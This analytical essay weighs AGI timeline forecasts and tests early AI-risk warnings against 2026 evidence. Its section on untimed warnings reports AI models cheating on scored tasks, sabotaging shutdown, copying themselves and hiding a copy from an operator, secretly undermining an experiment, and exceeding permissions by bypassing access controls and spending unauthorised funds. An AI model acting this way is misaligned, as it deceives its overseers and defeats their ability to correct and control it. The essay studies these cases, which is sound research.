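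| 2023 | 2033 | 10 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 8 years |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

The February 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the latest figure comes from Metaculus in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) gives the January 2026 figure and a median of July 2031 for the start of 2025.

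Between 2021 and 2023 the site's median forecast moved 16 years earlier, so a funder who had planned around 2049 was soon relying on an outdated forecast. Later swings were smaller, and the forecasters had allowed for them. In February 2025 they gave a 50% chance that the date would fall between October 2026 and April 2038, a range that includes both 2026 medians.

Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system, which must do things like solve the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and explore every room of an old video game. The Decoder reported that the median forecast for this easier milestone moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median of December 2026 in December 2024 and September 2027 by July 2026. Forecasters seem to have put the milestone much too late at first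 and then slightly too early.

Professional researchers' forecasts changed just as abruptly. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds to machines outperforming humans at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. But in the same 2023 survey, the even-odds date for machines being able to do every human occupation was 2116. The two events are almost the same, so the change of wording made a difference of 69 years, about five times the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

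80,000 Hours explains why forecasts swung in 2025. Early that year, new "reasoning" models raised hopes that training on mathematics and code would also make AI better at messier work. This mostly didn't happen, and analysts found that much of the improvement came from letting models work longer on each answer, which is expensive to repeat, so forecasters moved their dates later. The article was based on a podcast recorded in late January 2026. By February, 80,000 Hours had added a note that timelines were "suddenly very short again" after several impressive releases.

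Individual forecasters also moved together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), only one of the people it tracks moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were reacting to the same news, and if they all overreact to it, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error.

### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

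Metaculus' question about general AI is still open, so nobody can score those medians yet. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions with nearer dates, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

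| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91 and one of 8.6% gets 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible score. The experts did better on all four outcomes, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

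The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Readers therefore can't correct the AI forecasts by assuming that every technology will come sooner than forecasters expect.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

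The superforecasters' largest error may have been underestimating the cost of training runs. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The commenter adds that a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy had publicly predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025.

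The institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members have made similar mistakes. In one round, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

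In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. This rise, in less than three weeks, was about 84% of the increase the median expert expected over eight months.

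### A median of 2050 and the pace of 2026

In the same spring survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use the institute's strict definition. Under that definition, most of the panel must agree that an affordable AI system beats 90th-percentile professionals, by 2025 standards, at no less than 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job.

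Since then, or slightly earlier, several tests of AI have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve all the environments and that the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

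A date around 2050 could still be right. The definition covers every desk job, so AI could take over most office work in the 2030s and still not meet it because of one remaining profession. Members also had to predict when other members would agree that it had been met, which could be years after the event. Such questions are easy to misread. The comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute had to correct its first report on the panel over one of them.

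But the panel's record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than it forecast. Its members underestimated AI's progress over periods of months, and they made their AGI forecasts before most of the advances of 2026. It is harder to say how much earlier to expect AGI. Metaculus' median in July was about 20 years earlier than the panel's, and the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

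### What *AI 2027* predicted

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates its programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence within the year. In one ending the AI kills everyone by mid-2030, and in another governments intervene and humanity survives.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who didn't notice the forecast's date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

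The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, explains that they tried to give the most likely version of the main events, but had to fill in details they knew were individually improbable, such as the AI's exact goals. It would be unfair to count these details as confident forecasts.

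AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened.

| | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

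Overall, the authors judged that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's speed. That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. A simple average of all 15 is 75%, but seven concerned computing power, and the authors didn't want those to dominate the result. The figure also depends on whether progress is compared with a graph they had published, which contained an error, or with the model behind it. The length of programming tasks AI could complete was growing at 66% of the speed on the graph, but at 104% of the speed in a typical run of the model.

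In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from no longer counting the old benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. The forecasters also admitted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had hardly risen in the poll they had chosen to measure it.

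Even at 65%, this is an impressive record for such a detailed scenario, although the authors graded it themselves. The record covers only the easier predictions, since those about superintelligence and human extinction concern 2027 and later.

### What a missed date costs

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's moved even more, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when *AI 2027* came out, and then to 2035 by the following November, according to the AI Futures Project.

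News outlets treated the later dates as a retreat. A Guardian story that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said that he and his colleagues were "backpedaling". Several outlets compared a most likely year with a median, and also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed Lifland's by default. The project corrected them but acknowledged that it had not made its old medians prominent.

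Misreadings like this can make readers lose more trust in a forecaster than they should. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another who gives it 5%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the reader's trust in the first should fall only from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or 39%. If the reader wrongly remembers the first forecaster as 95% sure, it falls to 5%.

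Yudkowsky thought the title alone would do this damage. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, he wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, partly at the expense of other people who warn about AI. Kokotajlo replied that the authors would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand. Another participant thought the title would matter little, because if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody would care that the scenario was early, and if it wasn't, calling it *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped.

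The *AI 2027* authors have so far kept their audience despite revising their forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and in July 2026 Axios gave early coverage to the group's next proposal, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project (2026) records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September. The date in the forecast probably helped attract this attention. But 2027 hasn't begun, and nobody has measured whether officials have become more sceptical of other warnings.

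Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI will exist by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives this a probability of about 6%, but thinks the company deserves some credit for making a prediction at all. He had to define "powerful AI" more exactly before anyone could judge the prediction, so even a dated forecast can leave people arguing about whether it came true.

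### Short timelines, long timelines and whom to trust

A funder might hope to settle the disagreement about AGI by checking who has been right about recent progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

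The benchmark questions with dates up to 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those with later dates scored 0.059. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39) and is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, from about −6 to 2.

Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. For example, Erdil expects AGI much later than Lifland does, largely because he doubts that high test scores mean it is close. A good record of forecasting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that either man is right about AGI, but it is a reason not to dismiss either camp as ignorant of how AI is progressing.

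The survey also included few real sceptics. Ninety percent of its participants expected the milestone by 2040, so it compared people with short timelines to people with slightly longer ones. It can't show how someone who expects AGI in 2070 would have done.

To decide whom to trust, a funder can ask both sides questions on which their theories disagree, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research or how many jobs AI can do on its own. The AI Futures Project has started to do this by basing its forecasts partly on how much faster AI makes programmers. Until such questions are answered, funders have little reason to trust only one side.

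### Capability, adoption and harm

The survey's participants forecast test scores much better than they forecast AI's effects on the world. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
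| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

For the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly what good calibration requires. Participants were overconfident about revenue. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure they were given was slightly out of date, which explains only part of the error.

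The good results on benchmarks may also make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percentage points too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and about 10 points too high afterwards, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects badly because they have less data on them. Other records support this only in part. *AI 2027* was nearly right about revenue and wrong about public concern. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions a year on topics from research to politics, counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions as correct and another 13 as partly correct. That record is hard to judge because the predictions don't come with probabilities.

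Forecasts of harm have been tested least. Participants in the 2025 survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these estimates is 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The ratings also describe what a model could help someone do. Whether anyone is hurt depends on attackers and defences too, which a forecaster who is excellent at predicting test scores may know little about.

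### Errors of years and decisions that take years

Whether these errors matter depends on how long a decision takes to have an effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, a little over five years later. A company might develop a new safety test in one year, and Ord's example of AI governance suggests that a research field takes about ten to develop. Subtracting each lead time from Metaculus' two medians for 2026 gives the latest date to start.

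| Measure | Lead time | Using the January median | Using the July median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety test | 1 year | November 2032 | November 2029 |
| Major law | 5 years | November 2028 | November 2025 |
| Research field | 10 years | November 2023 | November 2020 |

The three-year change in the forecast doesn't affect this year's decision about the test, which could wait under either median, or about the research field, which should already exist. It matters a great deal for the law, because in January a government could have thought it had almost three years to spare, but by July it was eight months late.

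A government that plans to be ready by the median date also has only an even chance of being ready in time. For a 75% chance, it would use the date by which forecasters see a 25% chance of arrival. In February 2025 that date was October 2026, so work on a law that takes five years should have begun in October 2021. The European Commission had started a few months earlier, when Metaculus' median was 2049, which was no reason to hurry.

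## How untimed warnings about AI have done

A warning that capable AI systems will resist being shut down can be tested against what AI systems have done so far, as long as people settle what would count against it. The warning has no date, so a year without resistance can't refute it. A believer can say that the systems weren't capable enough yet.

### Turning a warning into a test

The first step in checking an untimed warning is to restate it as a claim about what systems will tend to do once they reach a given level of skill at pursuing goals. For example, "AI will cheat" becomes "agents that developers train with automatic scoring will often get a high score without doing the job". Anyone can check this claim once such agents exist, regardless of when that happens.

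The next step is to find out what people who rejected the warning expected, because an observation that both sides thought equally likely favours neither. The weight of an observation is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the warning is right divided by its probability if the rival view is right. Multiplying the old odds of the warning against the rival view by this ratio gives the new odds.

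The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a funder gives the claim about cheating a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The rival view is that training mostly gives agents the aims their developers intend. Tests then find that several new agents cheat, which the funder considers 80% likely under the claim and 40% likely under the rival view. The finding is twice as likely under the claim, so the odds double to 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 33%. A year later, the newest agents hardly cheat. If that is 20% likely under the claim and 60% likely under the rival view, the odds fall to 1 to 6 and the probability to 14%. The funder now believes the claim slightly less than at the start, although agents did cheat as the warning said.

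Counting related incidents separately can badly distort this calculation. If a company publishes 19 incidents and each one doubles the funder's odds, they rise from 1:4 to about 131,000:1. But agents from one company share much of their training, so incidents after the first few add little evidence.

Anyone who counts misbehavior by AI agents as evidence for a warning must count good behavior as at least some evidence against it. Suppose a believer explains away a low rate of cheating by saying that it only shows developers worked hard to prevent it, and so is just as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. The probabilities of a low rate and a high rate must add up to 100% in either case, so a high rate is also equally likely whether the warning is right or wrong, and can't support it.

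### Three early warnings

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early warning at a conference in March 2008. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot that "will resist being turned off" because it can't win games while it is off. He said it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

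The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". These aims include staying in existence, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if doing so had no drawback.

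Bostrom also limited the claim mainly to superintelligence, and he said that an agent facing equally powerful rivals might gain little by expanding. He thought people could predict these aims but not the particular actions an agent would take to achieve them. These limits make the argument more plausible, but also harder to test because today's agents are not superintelligent.

A third warning is that systems will satisfy the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, which researchers now call reward hacking. In his talk, Omohundro imagined that the chess robot kept a count of its wins. If its goal was to make that number as big as possible, it could raise the number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what people want to happen in the world, and "then you don't have that problem". This is very hard for today's developers, who train agents with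 scoring programs that can reward only what they detect, so reward hacking has become a routine hazard.

Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make highly capable systems less of a threat than Omohundro feared. Sharadin questions the reasoning behind such warnings in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, pointing out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters in practice because a resource that would help with a goal in some imaginable situation may be useless to an agent in its actual one.

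### Cheating

The warning that AI would follow the letter of an instruction but not its purpose has the most evidence behind it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute all cheated on hacking tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

A larger experiment that month tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated, for example by finding published solutions online, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. Explicit instructions not to cheat cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned of automatic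 failure, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

The fall to 8.5% suggests that much of the cheating happened because the instructions hadn't ruled it out, which is what a gap between the instructions' wording and their purpose would produce. The remaining 8.5% is more worrying, because those agents broke an explicit rule.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully people look for it. Kouremetis notes that an audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a standard hacking test. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

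Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. The table gives rates for seven of the 20 models. The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026).

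| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating was therefore common in 2026, as the warning implied, but no one could have predicted from the warning that cheating rates would differ nearly eightyfold between models from the same year. Even among Google DeepMind's models, rates differed almost eightfold.

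### Shutdown, copying and resources

The evidence for self-preservation comes mostly from staged tests. In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Someone who expected intelligent systems to become ethical or obedient would have predicted no sabotage. The other 93 runs are evidence against a strong drive to survive, which should have led to sabotage more often.

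*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. Instead, it saved its memory files to a public site and asked readers to copy them. When its operator asked it to remove the copy, it removed the visible one and secretly made another. This looks very much like the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot. But the model learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and it may have been imitating them.

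In their main sabotage test, Lynch and colleagues told an AI research agent that its team would go ahead with an experiment the agent had objected to on behalf of another model. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 runs, and Kimi K2.6 took a secret, unauthorised step in one. The other ten models did neither in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common, with models blocking or changing the experiment without permission but telling the team in 88 of the 240 runs.

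Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be from 34% to 74%, and a model that showed none in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

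Gemini's stated reason was that the experiment would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. This doesn't fit Bostrom's argument well, because it is closer to a moral objection than to a reason any agent would have whatever its goals.

Evidence from outside staged tests comes mainly from OpenAI. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded data without permission. Another paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency that its testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, each agent questioned whether the action was ethical or allowed, and then went ahead. Such reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a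 model acted, but these agents had at least noticed the problem.

A list of cases shows that something happens but not how often. OpenAI's 19 cases would be a far higher rate if its agents had done a thousand tasks than if they had done a billion. The list may also be incomplete, since the company found some of the cases so late, and a company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't.

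METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources and rates how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to conceal this. In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived people to some degree. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. Today's agents are evidently much worse at hiding their actions than the superintelligence Bostrom imagined.

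### Ordinary explanations

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, sees OpenAI's summer cases as early signs of the behaviour Bostrom described. In one, OpenAI had trained a model to keep working for long periods without giving up, and the model treated the limits of its test environment as one more obstacle. OpenAI's own account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, makes the milder claim that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

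Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suggests that the training was at fault. If a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheat and makes further cheating more likely. This explanation supports Omohundro's old warning about the win counter, which describes almost exactly the same problem. But if an agent breaks into a system because similar tricks earned rewards in training, the break-in isn't evidence for another old warning, that agents with almost any goal would seek access and resources.

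An agent that gathered more money or access than its task required, or kept them after finishing the task, would be evidence for Bostrom's claim. The agent with the cryptocurrency used it to complete its task, so that case fits both Bostrom's claim and the explanation that the agent was just doing its task.

Some critics blame one company, OpenAI. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* lists three failures in how OpenAI trained its models, beginning with GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which it traces to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Poor choices at OpenAI may explain why so many of the serious cases come from there, but they can't explain cheating in general, since 21 of the 22 models that Kouremetis tested cheated, and OpenAI's newest models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests.

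### Falling rates

Some kinds of misbehaviour have become rarer. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has reported substantial progress on older tests in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. In Gray Swan's tests, both Gemini 4 models in the table cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind's previous generation. The models may differ in size as well as age, so the comparison is only a rough sign of improvement.

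Progress of this kind is hard to reconcile with the idea that such behaviour is almost impossible to reduce. It fits Omohundro's wording, which allowed for developers who counteract the drives. It gives little support to Waser's view that intelligence alone produces good behaviour, because Anthropic was working to reduce the problem.

Some of the improvement may come from models suspecting that they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. In 12 of its 20 runs in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference here.

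Bostrom wrote that an agent might cooperate while cooperation served its goal, and that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once cooperation stopped serving it. Good test results are weak evidence against that claim, because such an agent would produce them too. Bad results that come from ordinary cheating are weak evidence for it, by the rule about escape clauses.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the developers want, was very unlikely to pervade its models' behaviour. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training,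 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief, relied only on Anthropic's own report, and was subject to Anthropic's veto, though METR says the conclusions didn't change before publication.

### What the early arguments missed

Early writers pictured a single program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can step in. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord contrasts this with today's gradual loop, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems improve the technology together. People can notice and correct problems along the way, so they don't have to specify human values perfectly before they start.

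Ord also says that earlier thinkers would have found it miraculous that AI systems reason in human language. Researchers learned much of what they know about the cases above by reading that reasoning, which included Gemini's plan to "intervene subtly". Ord fears that developers will give up this advantage for a modest gain in efficiency.

Because of these omissions, a funder who took the old account literally would have put money into specifying human values in advance. They would have had little reason to fund research on monitoring AI systems' written reasoning, which now looks very useful.

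Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Developers have instead built general systems trained on human writing, and these systems reproduce much of what people say about morality. This tendency may have contributed to the misbehaviour in the sabotage test.

People tend to remember the warnings that came true, and the three discussed here are famous partly because recent events resemble them. Scoring everything a document predicted, including the parts nobody quotes, partly corrects for this. Here is a rough attempt for Omohundro's paper and talk.

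| Prediction | By late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Systems will resist being turned off | Seen in some tests |
| They will copy themselves | Seen in a simulation |
| They will take resources without permission | Seen in a few real cases |
| They will improve themselves by changing their own software | AI helps with this work, but people direct it |
| They will turn their goals into an explicit mathematical function | No sign of this in today's models |
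| They will protect their measure of success from corruption | Agents often tamper with the scoring instead |

Omohundro could fairly reply that the last three apply only to more powerful systems, and that a developer's scoring program differs from an agent's own measure of success. But the first three deserve less credit if the last three can never count against him. This exercise also covers only one author, chosen because he is remembered. A proper test would need a list of all the warnings from the period, much as Mullins assembled whole documents of dated forecasts.

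### What the warnings guided

The old warnings have been most useful for deciding what to look for. Hardly anyone would think to test whether a model interferes with its own shutdown without a reason to expect it. Lynch and colleagues say they aimed to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", and Gray Swan lists its cheating test under the heading "loss of control". The warnings also gave researchers a reason to study how scoring goes wrong before it caused trouble outside the laboratory.

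Untimed warnings were less help in designing the tests. OpenAI says its long-running model failed in ways that its existing tests hadn't captured. The company suspended access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The general warning that agents would overstep their limits was correct, but OpenAI had to watch a real agent to learn how it would overstep them.

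The warnings didn't help funders decide how much to spend. A funder who accepted all three in 2012 couldn't have worked out whether agents would cheat in 1% of runs or 60%, or how much the rate would vary between developers. Those figures largely determine whether another million dollars for research on cheating is well spent, and they came from tests in 2026.

The warnings also did not indicate how soon the trouble would come. Eighteen years passed between Omohundro's talk and OpenAI's published cases, but his argument was equally consistent with a gap of five years or fifty. A funder who expected such agents by 2013 would have been right about the problem but might have spent the money more than a decade early.

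The new evidence hasn't removed this weakness. Cases of agents cheating in 2026 make the old arguments more credible, but they are little help in predicting when an agent will be able to do catastrophic harm. If METR is right that the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the risk could rise as the models improve, and Anthropic's report lists sudden changes in abilities and behaviour among its limitations. In September, OpenAI said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A government can't tell from that statement whether "much longer" means six months or five years.

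## When governments should act: now, later or on a trigger

A government that regulates AI early may restrict the wrong things and then find the law hard to repeal. If it waits for proof, the harm may come first. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up much more slowly. According to the report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, progress up to 2030 might plateau, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. A government therefore has little idea how long it has to act.

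People who doubt the danger face the same dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor accept at the start of their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They add that governments still have to set priorities and, for example, don't worry much about alien invasions.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when to delay a decision, using the example of a natural area that its owner could develop or leave wild. The owner can develop the area later but can't undo development. An owner who expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth therefore has a reason to wait, even if development looks slightly better today. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

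Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, a company that builds today expects a profit of $600. One that waits a year and builds only if the price rises expects $773 in today's money. Waiting is worth $173 more, even though building today is also profitable on average.

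The company loses only a year's sales by waiting, but a government that waits could suffer a catastrophe it can't reverse, and in that case the same theory favours acting early. But laws are also hard to reverse in practice, because agencies and companies come to depend on them and nobody can recover the inventions that a ban prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

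An invented example shows how the two considerations compare. Suppose there is an even chance that some danger is real, and the government will learn the truth in a year. The harm would cost 10 units, and a permanent law that prevents it costs 4. Passing the law now costs 4 whatever the truth turns out to be. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, the government pays 10 if the harm comes during the year, and otherwise pays 4 for the law. Let *h* be the chance that a real danger strikes within the year. Waiting then costs, on average,

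½ × (10*h* + 4(1 − *h*)) = 2 + 3*h*.

The government should therefore wait unless *h* is above two-thirds.

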